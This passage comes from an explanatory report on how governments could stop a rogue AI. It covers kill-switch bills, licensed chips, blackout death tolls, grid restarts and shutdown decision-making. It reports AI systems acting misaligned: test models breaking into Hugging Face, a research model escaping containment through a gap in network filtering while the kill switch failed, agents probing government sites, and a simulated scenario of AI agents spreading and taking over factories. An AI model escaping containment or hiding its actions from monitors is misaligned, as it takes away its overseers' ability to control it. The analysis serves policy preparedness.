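Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in July 2026 to fill part of this gap. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). Congress had not passed the bill when Perez's study appeared in October.

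The *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) would let the homeland security secretary order a company to act after certain incidents, including interference with a shutdown instruction, unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage, and an AI hiding its actions from a monitoring system. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

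Under the bill, a company could ask the secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours, or go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Asking the secretary wouldn't suspend the order, which suits an emergency. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, which would help investigators find other copies. It would also have to confirm that it had carried out the order, and the government would then check.

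Ignoring an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. That would be ruinous for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for the bill to apply. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it could afford to defy the order for quite a while.

The bill also might not apply to the agent in the Brown example, because the mid-sized firm running it would probably earn too little from AI to meet the revenue threshold. The bill might cover the original developer, but the developer can't control the firm's copy. The data centre only rents out space and power, so it wouldn't normally count as an AI company under the bill. The secretary could widen the definitions each year, but would have to foresee the problem.

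Another uncertainty is the bill's exemption for structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in began as a test, so lawyers for the developer could argue that it didn't count as an incident.

Perez notes that no measure in the bill covers servers, processors or the power supply. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, came somewhat closer. It would have required model developers and some operators of computing clusters to be able to carry out a shutdown, and would have made developers consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Colgan and colleagues think current proposals generally focus too much on who should decide to stop a system and too little on how to do it.

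Some opponents don't want a switch at all, as the title of the International Center for Law & Economics' *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* indicates. An attacker could imitate an official and order a shutdown, a real danger that Perez discusses. The more people who can give a stop order, the more there are to impersonate. Perez therefore recommends that operators use equipment the AI can't control to verify who sent an order and whether that person has the authority to give it.

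#### Chips that need permission to run

Disabling the chips themselves would work even if a data centre had backup diesel generators. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that work only while they have a valid licence. A regulator or manufacturer could then stop a chip by refusing to renew its licence.

Licensed chips would stop unless someone let them continue, so an AI running on them would stop even if nobody decided to shut it down. But if the licensing system failed, hospitals and businesses could lose their computers by accident.

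Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but that chipmakers would have to strengthen them against tampering. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated the technological readiness of such controls as low. Most chips already in use would lack them, so a rogue AI could run on older hardware for some years.

### Britain's last-resort powers

The best-developed British proposal, *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026), would let the government act on the data centre itself. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed it with 11 other sponsors from the Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru parties and one independent. The House of Commons had not considered it by early June 2026.

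Under the amendment, ministers could make regulations allowing the secretary of state to shut down a data centre or an AI system inside it. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI had contributed to a security failure and that this carried a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale loss of life or disruption to essential services. The government would have to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days. The operator could ask the High Court to cancel the order or award compensation.

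Sobel's text addresses several of the practical problems that Colgan and colleagues raise. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure line to the government, and hold regular drills. If an operator refused, officials could close the site and turn off its systems, so backup generators would matter much less. The site would also have to complete a review before it reopened, which might prevent someone from restarting the AI by mistake.

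The definitions leave a gap, though. The emergency has to involve an AI that a data centre has "used or deployed", meaning one available to many people in Britain or to essential services. That might exclude a stolen copy running in secret and a model still in testing, like the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, also proposed an amendment on the subject. The government rejected the idea in September 2026, but *Guardrails for growth*, a House of Commons committee report, discussed it that November in a passage on a "power to stop".

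Other countries have passed laws that go further. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can order an emergency shutdown of an AI service to prevent imminent harm to people, unless whoever receives the order has good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency because no particular body is responsible for it. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but no public authority has the power to press it. Of the 40 laws, standards and company policies that Perez surveyed, only seven contain binding requirements to stop anything, and none covers the power supply.

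### What one country's switch could do

One objection to the British proposal is that most AI computing is outside Britain, so closing every British data centre would barely affect an AI with copies in Virginia or Singapore.

The best reply is that a national switch would still work against an AI that depended on machines in that country, including one that had only just escaped. Any joint response would also need national switches. If 20 governments agreed to shut down the same AI at once, each would have to be able to find the machines in its country and give its operators a lawful order, because the AI could keep running in any country that was unable to do so.

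*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, describes the switch as a set of procedures for shutting down advanced AI quickly, rather than a physical button. Britain could write and practise such procedures without waiting for other countries, which could then copy them. The United States could achieve much more by acting first, since it has far more of the computers and most of the leading developers.

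Officials in any country would need to prepare in advance the orders to cut power, because an AI able to move directly to a foreign server could do so before their first meeting ended.

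## What blackouts cost in lives and money

If officials couldn't tell which machines a rogue AI was using, they might consider cutting electricity to a whole region. Ordinary blackouts are the best guide to how that would affect residents. Death certificates seldom mention a power failure, so researchers usually estimate excess deaths, which are the deaths that occurred minus the number expected without the blackout, based on other years. The estimate has a wide margin of error, but it includes people who died because an ambulance was late or an oxygen machine stopped.

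| Blackout | People without power | Duration | Excess deaths | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, August 2003 | Over 8 million in the city, 55 million in all | About a day in most of the city | About 90 in the city | $4 billion to $10 billion across the United States |
| Puerto Rico, from September 2017 | Nearly all of 3.3 million | 84 days for the average household | About 3,000 | About $90 billion, much of it storm damage |
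| Texas, February 2021 | Probably about 12 million | Up to four days | About 700 in one week | $80 billion to $130 billion |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Over 50 million | About 10 hours | About 167 in Spain, none detected in Portugal | €1.6 billion in Spain |

### New York in August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected 55 million people from New York City to Ontario, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*. It began just after four on a hot afternoon. Most of the city lost power for about a day, but Fox News reported that some other places were without it for up to four days.

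Anderson and Bell (2012) built a statistical model of deaths in the city from 1987 to 2005, allowing for weather, season and long-term trends. During the blackout, deaths from accidents were 122 per cent above normal and deaths from disease were 25 per cent above normal, for a total of about 90 excess deaths. The accident figure is uncertain, with a range of 28 to 287 per cent, because few people die in accidents on an ordinary day. Disease probably caused most of the excess deaths.

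Anderson and Bell looked for signs that the blackout had only killed people who were so ill that they would have died within days anyway, and found none. If it had, the city should have had unusually few deaths soon afterwards, but the risk of death stayed slightly raised for the rest of August.

### Texas in February 2021

Most of the Texas blackout was deliberate. As temperatures fell on 15 February, power stations and gas wells froze while people turned up their heating. The grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to disconnect customers so that demand wouldn't exceed supply. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the federal inquiry, reports that these cuts lasted nearly three days and peaked at 20,000 megawatts. Together with smaller cuts in neighbouring regions, they were the largest controlled disconnection in American history.

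The inquiry reports that more than 4.5 million people were affected, while *Changing sensitivity to cold weather in Texas power demand* reports roughly 12 million. The lower figure probably counts households or customer accounts, since 4.5 million Texas households would contain about 12 million people.

The state's final count was 246 deaths, of which it classed 148 as direct, 92 as indirect and six as possible (Svitek, 2022). The count includes people who died of their injuries as late as June. Some of the deaths had nothing to do with electricity. Insurance Journal (2022) lists 22 deaths on dangerous roads and nine from falls and similar injuries, which ice causes even without a blackout.

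BuzzFeed News (2021) estimated that 702 more people died than expected in the week ending 20 February, with a range of 426 to 978. The official count at the time was 151. The estimate excluded Covid-19 deaths and used deaths from 2015 to 2019 to predict a normal winter. The blackout didn't cause all 702 deaths, because severe cold also kills people whose heating works. But the estimate leaves out anyone who died in later weeks, so several hundred deaths from the blackout seems a reasonable estimate.

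FERC and NERC cite an estimate by analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas that the outages cost Texas $80 billion to $130 billion. That equals two to three weeks of the state's economic output, but the cuts lasted four days at most, so lost production can't explain the total. Burst pipes and other damage must account for much of it. Utilities failed to deliver nearly 1,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity, so each missing kilowatt-hour cost roughly $80 to $130, compared with the about 12 cents a household normally pays.

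Other methods give far smaller sums. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input–Output Methods* tested models that trace how lost sales in one industry reduce sales in others. The initial loss ranged from $67 million to $192 million, depending on whether the researchers estimated it from households that lost power, undelivered electricity or the darkness visible from satellites. Starting from the $67 million estimate, knock-on losses came to $84 million under one model and $4.5 billion under another, a fiftyfold difference. These models count only business losses and leave out household damage such as flooded homes.

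### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria reached Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and wrecked its grid. The last customers waited about 11 months to get power back, and for most of that time the government's death toll was 64.

*Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* explains why that number was so low. Puerto Rico had not adopted the US federal protocol for certifying disaster deaths, which records both direct and indirect causes. If a patient died because an oxygen machine stopped and the doctor wrote "heart failure" on the death certificate, the official toll did not include that death.

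Later estimates differ partly because they cover different periods:

| Estimate | Method | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | Deaths that officials linked to the storm | To the end of 2017 |
| 961 | Excess deaths, by BuzzFeed News | About the first six weeks |
| 1,052 | Excess deaths, by the New York Times | To 31 October 2017 |
| 2,975 | Excess deaths, in a study for the Puerto Rican government | To February 2018 |
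| 3,000 to 3,500 | Review of the earlier estimates | To early spring 2018 |
| 4,645 | Household survey led by Harvard researchers | To the end of 2017 |

The survey's estimate is the most quoted and the least certain. Interviewers visited 3,299 households and heard about 38 deaths after the hurricane. Scaling up from so few deaths gave a range of 793 to 8,498, which includes the government's 2,975. The review's range is probably the best guide, because it accounts for the many people who left the island. A smaller population would normally have fewer deaths, so a method that doesn't adjust for this will miss some of the excess deaths.

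None of these figures separates deaths caused by the blackout from deaths caused by the hurricane's other damage, such as destroyed homes and blocked roads. But BuzzFeed News's count for the first six weeks is a third of the government's total, so people apparently kept dying at an unusual rate long after the storm. BuzzFeed News ran the same analysis for Hurricane Harvey, which flooded parts of Texas a month before Maria, and found no clear rise in deaths. Harvey didn't leave a whole population without electricity for months. But it killed about 100 people, so the method can miss a toll of that size in a state as large as Texas.

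### Spain and Portugal in April 2025

The Iberian blackout began at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. Official investigators found that the voltage on the Spanish grid had risen too high. Generators disconnected to protect themselves, which pushed the voltage up further, and the grid collapsed within seconds. Spain had 99 per cent of its supply back by seven the next morning. In Portugal, about half the population had power by late evening, and the rest got it back overnight.

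Officials confirmed seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal from the 2025 blackout. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days, with a range of 28 to 300. Most were among women aged 85 or over. It found almost no excess in Portugal, perhaps because power returned sooner there or because its elderly care is more centralised.

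Researchers at Spain's mortality monitoring system were less sure. In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) estimated 147 excess deaths over the same three days, with a range from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more. Of the 162 spring days they compared across six years, 11 began a three-day period with a larger excess without a national blackout.

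Over the full week, Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear evidence of excess deaths in Spain. They suggest that some very frail people died a few days earlier than they would have otherwise. Ten hours without power in mild weather may therefore have killed a few hundred people in Spain or very few, and we can't tell which from the data.

Spain's main employers' federation estimated the economic loss at €1.6 billion, about a third of one day's national output. Many businesses could make up the lost sales later that week.

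### California's preventive cuts in 2019

The utility PG&E has repeatedly cut power to customers to prevent wildfires. In November 2018 one of its power lines started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people in northern California. The following autumn, the company switched off lines whenever it expected dry, strong winds. On 9 October 2019 it began cutting power to more than 700,000 customer accounts, or around two million people. A cut later that month affected more than 900,000 accounts.

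Most people had power again within two or three days. PG&E could have restored it much sooner if its crews had not first had to check thousands of kilometres of line for damage. After the first cut they found more than 100 places where the wind had broken equipment or blown branches onto it. With the power on, any of these might have started a fire, though nobody can say how many would have.

Michael Wara, an energy researcher at Stanford University, estimated that the first cut alone could have cost as much as $2.5 billion. The effect on health is much harder to measure. One man who depended on an oxygen machine died minutes after his power went off, but according to the autopsy, the cause was severe heart disease.

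PG&E handled much of this badly. Its website crashed while people were checking whether they would lose power. The state regulator later penalised it $106 million, partly for failing to warn roughly 50,000 customers, including more than 1,000 registered as needing electricity for medical reasons. During the late October cut, over half the mobile phone sites in Marin County, north of San Francisco, stopped working, so many residents couldn't receive fire warnings.

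The cuts also failed to prevent the Kincade Fire, which destroyed 374 buildings. On 23 October PG&E turned off local lines in part of Sonoma County but left on the high-voltage transmission line that started the fire, because the forecast wasn't bad enough to justify shutting it down. A government cutting power to stop an AI would also have to choose which circuits to leave on, and could make the same kind of mistake.

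PG&E could announce its planned shutoffs days ahead because a warning doesn't affect the wind, but a government facing a rogue AI might have to act in secret so that the AI couldn't prepare.

### How people die

Cold caused most of the deaths in Texas. According to Insurance Journal, 161 of the 246 people on the official list died of hypothermia, and 125 of those were 60 or older. When the power fails, electrically heated houses lose their heating at once. So do most gas-heated houses, because the boiler or furnace needs electricity for its fan, pump or controls.

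In hot weather the danger is losing air conditioning. Twelve residents of one Florida nursing home died after Hurricane Irma knocked out its cooling in September 2017. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* compared nursing homes across the state that lost power after the hurricane with those that didn't. Residents of homes that lost power were about 25 per cent more likely to die within a week and about 10 per cent more likely to die within a month. All the homes went through the same storm, so the comparison comes closer than most to isolating the effect of losing power.

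Results from the Texas blackout were similar. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* covered 1,174 nursing homes, of which 231 reported losing power or water. Residents of those 231 homes were more likely to die afterwards. Nursing homes have staff on duty all day, so frail people living alone may have been in even more danger.

Many people also depend on electrical medical equipment at home, such as ventilators and oxygen machines. In New York City, 7.6 per cent of households include someone who uses such equipment, according to the NYC Health Department. That is roughly 240,000 households. *Effects of the August 2003 Blackout*, by Prezant, Clair and colleagues, found that failed breathing equipment helped cause a surge in emergency calls and hospital visits in the city. Hospitals have generators, but they can't take in everyone whose machine at home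 has stopped.

Some people die because of what they use instead of mains electricity. Petrol generators and charcoal grills give off carbon monoxide, an odourless gas that can kill people in their sleep. It killed 19 people in Texas, and house fires killed another 10. In Spain and Portugal, carbon monoxide and fires caused four of the eight deaths that officials confirmed.

Water supplies fail more gradually. *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* notes that New York buildings with more than six floors need electric pumps to get water to the upper floors. The lifts stopped in the blackout too, so many elderly people had to climb the stairs in the heat or stay where they were. In Texas, burst pipes and failed pumps lowered the water pressure so much that authorities told more than 14 million people, including many with no working cooker, to boil their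 water.

A blackout also makes it harder to get help. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* summarises Anderson and Bell's suggested reasons for the rise in deaths in New York, including slow ambulances and closed pharmacies. The blackout in Spain interrupted death reporting for several days. During a longer blackout, officials might not know how many people were dying until it was over.

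The harm from a blackout depends on the season and time of day. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* found that an outage around Tokyo had little effect on deaths, and notes that New York's blackout struck when people were out, so rescuers had to free people from 800 lifts. Konstantinoudis and Riou, however, cite an estimate that deaths in Tokyo rose by 11 per cent in the three days after a typhoon caused a blackout in 2019. A government would do far less harm by cutting the power on a mild spring night than in a January freeze, but it might not be able to choose the timing in an AI emergency.

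### Restarting a grid

Texas came very close to a much worse blackout. An American grid has to run at about 60 cycles a second, and the frequency drops when customers use more power than generators supply. Early on 15 February, it fell so low that another 17,000 megawatts of generators would have disconnected automatically if it had stayed there for nine minutes. Operators brought it back up in just over four minutes by cutting off customers.

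If the whole grid had collapsed, engineers would have needed a black start. Most power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and control systems before they can start. A few, often hydroelectric dams or gas turbines with their own diesel engines, can start alone. Engineers begin with those and send power along a single line to a larger station so that it can start too. They connect customers in small groups, because adding too many at once would pull the frequency down and shut the stations off again. This creates several small grids, which engineers match in frequency and timing before joining them.

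Texas might not have restarted its grid as smoothly as Spain did. It had 28 generating units set aside for a black start, and KVUE, an Austin television station, reported that 23 of them broke down, ran below capacity or failed to start at some point during the storm. NBC DFW explains that Texas also has few connections to other grids, which would make a restart harder. Spain could draw power from France and Morocco. Parts of northern Spain and Andalusia, the regions nearest those connections, had electricity again by about 5 p.m.

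Magness (2021) told Congress in *Statement by Bill Magness, President and Chief Executive Officer, ERCOT* that a collapse could have left 90 per cent of Texans without power for weeks. He said the grid returned to normal as soon as there was enough electricity because operators had kept it running. Magness had an obvious reason to defend the cuts he had ordered, but his estimate of weeks would be plausible if the collapse had also damaged equipment. Spain recovered from a complete collapse in less than a day, with help from its neighbours and power stations that weren't frozen.

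A planned power cut is easier to reverse as long as some power stations keep running. Operators can disconnect streets or factories and reconnect them later while the rest of the grid stays at the right frequency. A government that turned off an entire region to stop an AI would lose this advantage, because the power stations would have to stop once they had no customers. Engineers would then need to do a black start, which means restarting the grid without outside power, though they would have undamaged equipment and time to plan.

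They could avoid one by keeping a small part of the grid running to supply hospitals, waterworks and a few power stations. Some computers would inevitably also stay on, and the AI might be using them. During a long shutdown, the batteries that operate substation switches run down, and so do those that keep the engineers' phones working. When power returns, every heater and refrigerator in the area comes on together, so demand is higher than before the cut.

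Even careful operators can cut off something the grid needs. In Texas, operators disconnected some gas facilities that supplied power stations, which made the shortage worse. The city of Denton lost its gas supply and had to cut electricity to nursing homes and water pumping stations.

### Models of outages that last for years

No modern country has gone entirely without electricity for a year, so the evidence on blackouts longer than a few months comes from models. Most of this work concerns global catastrophic infrastructure loss, which the 2026 review *No Place to Hide* describes as the disruption of infrastructure and industry across a continent or the whole world. The most likely cause is a long blackout, which could result from a solar storm, a cyberattack, an electromagnetic pulse, or a pandemic so deadly that power workers stay at home.

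Food is the main concern because modern farming depends on industry. Factories make the fertiliser and pesticides, refineries make tractor fuel, and electric pumps water the fields. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimated harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat without these inputs. The four crops provide 57 per cent of the calories people eat.

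The researchers divided the world's farmland into small squares and compared what farmers put into each with what they harvested. Their model has the form

ln(μ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

where μ is the expected harvest per hectare and each *x* is one condition, such as the amount of nitrogen, the use of machinery or the climate. Each β measures how strongly that condition matters. Because the formula uses a logarithm, taking away an input lowers the harvest by a percentage and not by a fixed number of tonnes. The researchers then reduced the inputs to what would be left after a global loss of electricity.

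In the first year, tractors could keep running, because the world holds about 147 million tonnes of diesel above ground and farms need the equivalent of 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. Fertiliser and pesticides would fall to about a tenth of normal, and irrigation with powered pumps would stop. From the second year, farmers would have no fuel, fertiliser or pesticides and would have to rely on manure and working cattle.

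| Crop | Fall in harvest, first year | Fall in harvest, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Some heavily industrialised farming regions, including much of central Europe, could lose up to 75 per cent. Most of Africa would lose less because its farmers use fewer industrial inputs.

Moersdorf and colleagues expect the real losses to be larger. The model assumes that farmers can get seeds and hand tools, know how to use them, and can still move food to the people who need it. It also compares different places rather than tracking what happens when one place loses fertiliser. A farmer in Iowa who lost fertiliser would still have seeds bred for heavy use of it. The model also predicts that rice harvests would rise by more than 10 per cent without pesticides. The researchers find this surprising and suspect that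 it comes from flaws in the data.

*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) models how those losses would affect world trade. It uses the harvests from the second year onwards and assumes that each country's exports would fall by the same percentage as its harvest. Most countries would lose 25 to 50 per cent of their food imports. Nearly every country would suffer to a similar degree, whereas a nuclear war that darkened the sky would cut off some countries almost completely and spare others.

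The model's assumption about exports is optimistic. It assumes that exports fall in proportion to the harvest, so a country that normally exports half its harvest and loses 30 per cent of it would export 30 per cent less. If its government fed its own people first, as many would, exports would fall by 60 per cent. Jehn and colleagues also leave out any wider breakdown of society. Their harvest figures come from Moersdorf and colleagues, so the two papers don't confirm each other.

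Neither paper estimates deaths. World food reserves typically last four to seven months, so most deaths from a shortage wouldn't be immediate, and people could eat much of the grain that now goes to animals. Both papers assume that the power stays off everywhere and nobody can restore it. A government that shut down a working grid for a month would be in a far better position, unless the month fell during planting or harvest.

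### Where the 90 per cent claim comes from

People who campaign for stronger grids often say that a year without electricity would kill up to 90 per cent of Americans. The claim goes back to a congressional hearing in July 2008 and a then unpublished thriller, William Forstchen's *One Second After*, in which 90 per cent of the population is dead within a year of an electromagnetic attack. Roscoe Bartlett, a congressman who had read an early copy, asked William Graham, the chair of a government commission on such attacks, about the figure. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* quotes the exchange.

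Graham replied that the country had no experience to go on. But he thought a rural economy like that of the past might support about 30 million people, a tenth of the population, and he treated the novel's figure as roughly right. Lowell Wood, a physicist on the commission, estimated tens of millions of deaths, "perhaps a great deal more".

Later witnesses repeated the figure without its source. Power Magazine reported that James Woolsey, a former head of the CIA, later told senators there were essentially two estimates of the death toll, two thirds of the population or 90 per cent. In *The EMP Threat*, a statement to Congress, Pry (2015) warned that such an event "could kill up to 9 of 10 Americans". Nobody has published a model that produces the figure, although by then it sounded like a research finding.

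Graham's reasoning makes some sense. About 30 million people lived in the United States around 1860, before there was an electricity grid, and modern cities can't feed themselves. But 30 million isn't the most people the country could support without a grid, because Americans farmed much less of their land then and had poorer crops.

Harvest figures also make 90 per cent look too high, at least if starvation is the cause. American farmers grow about 380 million tonnes of maize a year, mostly for animals and fuel. That contains nearly five times the calories the population needs. After the 48 per cent fall that Moersdorf and colleagues predict, the harvest would still contain about two and a half times the calories needed. People would be badly nourished on a diet of maize, but the country as a whole wouldn't run out of calories.

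The United States would lose 90 per cent of its people only if it could move almost no food or clean water for months and got no help from abroad. That might happen if lorries had no fuel and public order broke down. Wood's estimate of tens of millions of deaths is easier to believe, but no published calculation supports it either.

### How harm grows with time and area

The measured cases give a rough idea of how deaths rise as a blackout gets longer.

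| Blackout | Typical duration | Excess deaths per million people affected |
|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | About 10 hours | 4 |
| New York City, 2003 | About a day | 11 |
| Texas, 2021 | Up to four days | 60 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | 84 days | 900 |

The blackouts differed in more than duration, since Texas was freezing and a hurricane had just hit Puerto Rico. The figure for Texas would be about 155 if only 4.5 million people had lost power. A blackout across the whole United States, with 340 million people, would kill about 3,800 at New York's death rate and about 300,000 at Puerto Rico's. These numbers illustrate scale and are not forecasts.

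A national blackout could be worse than either calculation suggests, because nobody nearby could help. Puerto Rico received repair crews, generators and food from the mainland, and more than 100,000 people moved there. The larger the area without power, the fewer places can send help or take people in. Spare parts would also run short if the blackout had damaged equipment. Moersdorf and colleagues note that a large transformer, which changes the voltage on a power line, takes 12 to 24 months to make.

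Harm may also rise suddenly once supplies run out. Many hospitals have generator fuel for a few days, shops hold several days' worth of food, and waterworks need regular deliveries of chemicals. Nobody has measured this effect in a large rich country, so estimates for a national blackout lasting weeks are guesses that interpolate between the Texan data and the crop models.

Preparation could greatly reduce the harm from a blackout, though researchers have measured its effect in only a few places. The Florida comparison suggests that reliable backup power in nursing homes would save lives. Cheap carbon monoxide alarms and warnings about generators might have prevented some of the 19 poisonings in Texas. Heated public shelters would have helped people who could reach them over icy roads.

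Texas had also been warned. After a similar freeze in 2011, federal investigators recommended protecting power stations against the cold. In 2021, 81 per cent of the failures from freezing happened at temperatures the generating units were supposed to withstand, according to FERC and NERC.

Preparing for longer outages is expensive. In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (2021), Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that protecting the American grid against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost roughly $20 billion, and protecting grids worldwide about $100 billion. The American figure is at most a quarter of what Texas lost in one week. But this protection would not help people whose own government had turned off the power. Storing several years of food would help them, but Denkenberger and colleagues conclude that it is too expensive.

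Denkenberger and colleagues therefore also favour having a backup plan, in case protection fails or nobody pays for it. The crop model gives some idea of what a plan could achieve. During the first year, while fuel lasts, farmers could make hand tools and carts, save seed and learn to grow food without fertiliser. For a deliberate shutdown lasting weeks, the most useful preparations would be more ordinary, such as generators and fuel for water pumps, and an up-to-date list of people who need electricity to breathe.

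## When a shutdown would be worth its price

Whoever ordered a shutdown would probably have only hours to decide, without knowing how many people the shutdown would kill or whether it would stop the AI. No government has yet had to make that choice. The closest evidence comes from crisis exercises, other emergencies, and AI companies that have paused their own work.

### RAND's simulated crisis

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran with four different groups in 2025. The players took the roles of senior members of the US National Security Council and advised the president. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

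In the first turn, a cyberattack hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the controls of water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack on their own. The agents, whose goals were unknown, had spread through computers around the world and were taking over factories.

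The players' recommendations depended mainly on who they thought was attacking. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to head off a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, so a wrong guess in the first turn could have ruined the response in the second.

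The players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They chose to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They were more willing to accept disruptive measures because they did not know whether more attacks were coming.

All four groups doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of the machines under attack. They asked for a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug, and without one they used the government's general list of critical sectors. They also wanted to know how their emergency measures would affect the economy and ordinary people. Once they knew they were fighting an AI, their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Two groups discussed what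 to tell the public and couldn't agree on whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines themselves.

The exercise is weak evidence of what real leaders would do. Nobody's life was at stake, RAND had written the scenario around a loss of control, and Smith and colleagues report themes from the discussions without counting how many players favoured each option. It is better evidence that officials don't know what could be switched off or how. The players included former deputy secretaries of government departments, and even they were unsure.

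### Why leaders put off a costly stop

The essay *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, written around the end of 2023, argues that people in charge would delay a shutdown until it was almost too late. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 despite warnings about the cold, and all seven people on board died. In 2005 the mayor of New Orleans resisted ordering an evacuation until the day before Hurricane Katrina arrived. More than 70,000 people didn't get out, and hundreds died.

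According to the essay, this happens because the downsides of stopping are immediate and fall on people the decision-maker knows, while the benefits are uncertain and spread over everyone. A successful precaution also leaves no proof that it was needed. If NASA had postponed the launch, no explosion would have shown that the engineers were right.

These examples are a biased sample, because people remember the delays that ended in disaster. The essay also criticises NASA for leaving its Artemis I rocket outdoors as a hurricane approached in 2022, but the rocket survived and flew less than a week later. Some people have acted quickly in other emergencies, including the supervisor who stopped the Colonial pipeline and the operators who cut off customers to save the Texas grid. They already had the authority to act and knew what kind of danger they faced. A president asked to turn off a country's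 electricity because of an AI would have neither advantage.

The essay's main example is the OpenAI board's dismissal of chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. Staff and investors objected so strongly that he was back within days. One reader replied that the board failed because it never gave a convincing reason. On either account, a decision-maker needs evidence that can be shown to other people. Sharing it would be hard if it were secret, or if publishing it would tell the AI how investigators had found it.

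OpenAI has since tried to make stopping the default, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company says it aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects something worrying. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. But the two stages together could take an hour, slightly longer than the average hop in Palisade's copying experiment.

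The company has also been willing to stop its own research. It paused some training for two weeks that summer, then paused some training again in September because its first security improvements had not been enough (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that a research model had found a gap in the network filtering around its training environment, and that the kill switch failed.

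Pausing research is much easier than shutting down a service the public depends on, because an AI company's customers could keep using its existing models. Governments may be less willing than companies to accept even a research pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI expected to pause again, while President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes".

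### Three classes of response

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher tries to decide in advance how drastic a response should be by sorting measures into three classes based on how much infrastructure they disrupt.

| Class | What responders do | When they would do it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Watch the AI more closely, isolate particular systems, or close a single data centre | The incident doesn't justify disrupting wider infrastructure |
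| 1 | Close groups of data centres, divide or cut networks, disable robots | The threat justifies serious disruption |
| 2 | Shut down power and production over a wide area | People are about to lose control to the AI, and nothing milder will work |

Against a rogue AI, responders would move up through the classes deliberately, with more senior officials authorising each step. They would keep each measure in place until they had confirmed that the AI was no longer a threat. Gruetzemacher treats accidents differently. In an accident, such as many AI systems reacting to each other too fast for people to follow, nothing is trying to defeat the response, so an automatic circuit breaker can separate the systems and let engineers reset them.

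OpenAI's training jobs already stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

The choice of class should be proportionate, meaning that the threat should be at least roughly as bad as the damage the measure would cause. For example, if cutting a country's network would cost $50 billion, the government shouldn't do it to stop an AI that might steal $1 billion.

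At one point, though, Gruetzemacher describes the threshold as damage that society has already suffered. That would be a poor guide to a fast-growing threat. In the faster case of the copying calculation, the number of copies doubled about every two hours. If the damage grew at the same rate, it would rise from a tenth of the threshold to the full threshold in about seven hours. Governments would do better to compare the harm a measure would cause with the future harm it could prevent.

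Gruetzemacher also wants extremely strong evidence before anyone orders a shutdown in Class 2, but admits that such evidence may not arrive quickly. The framework sets out what a government should do once it has that evidence, and leaves detection and verification to other researchers.

### Restoring services without restoring the AI

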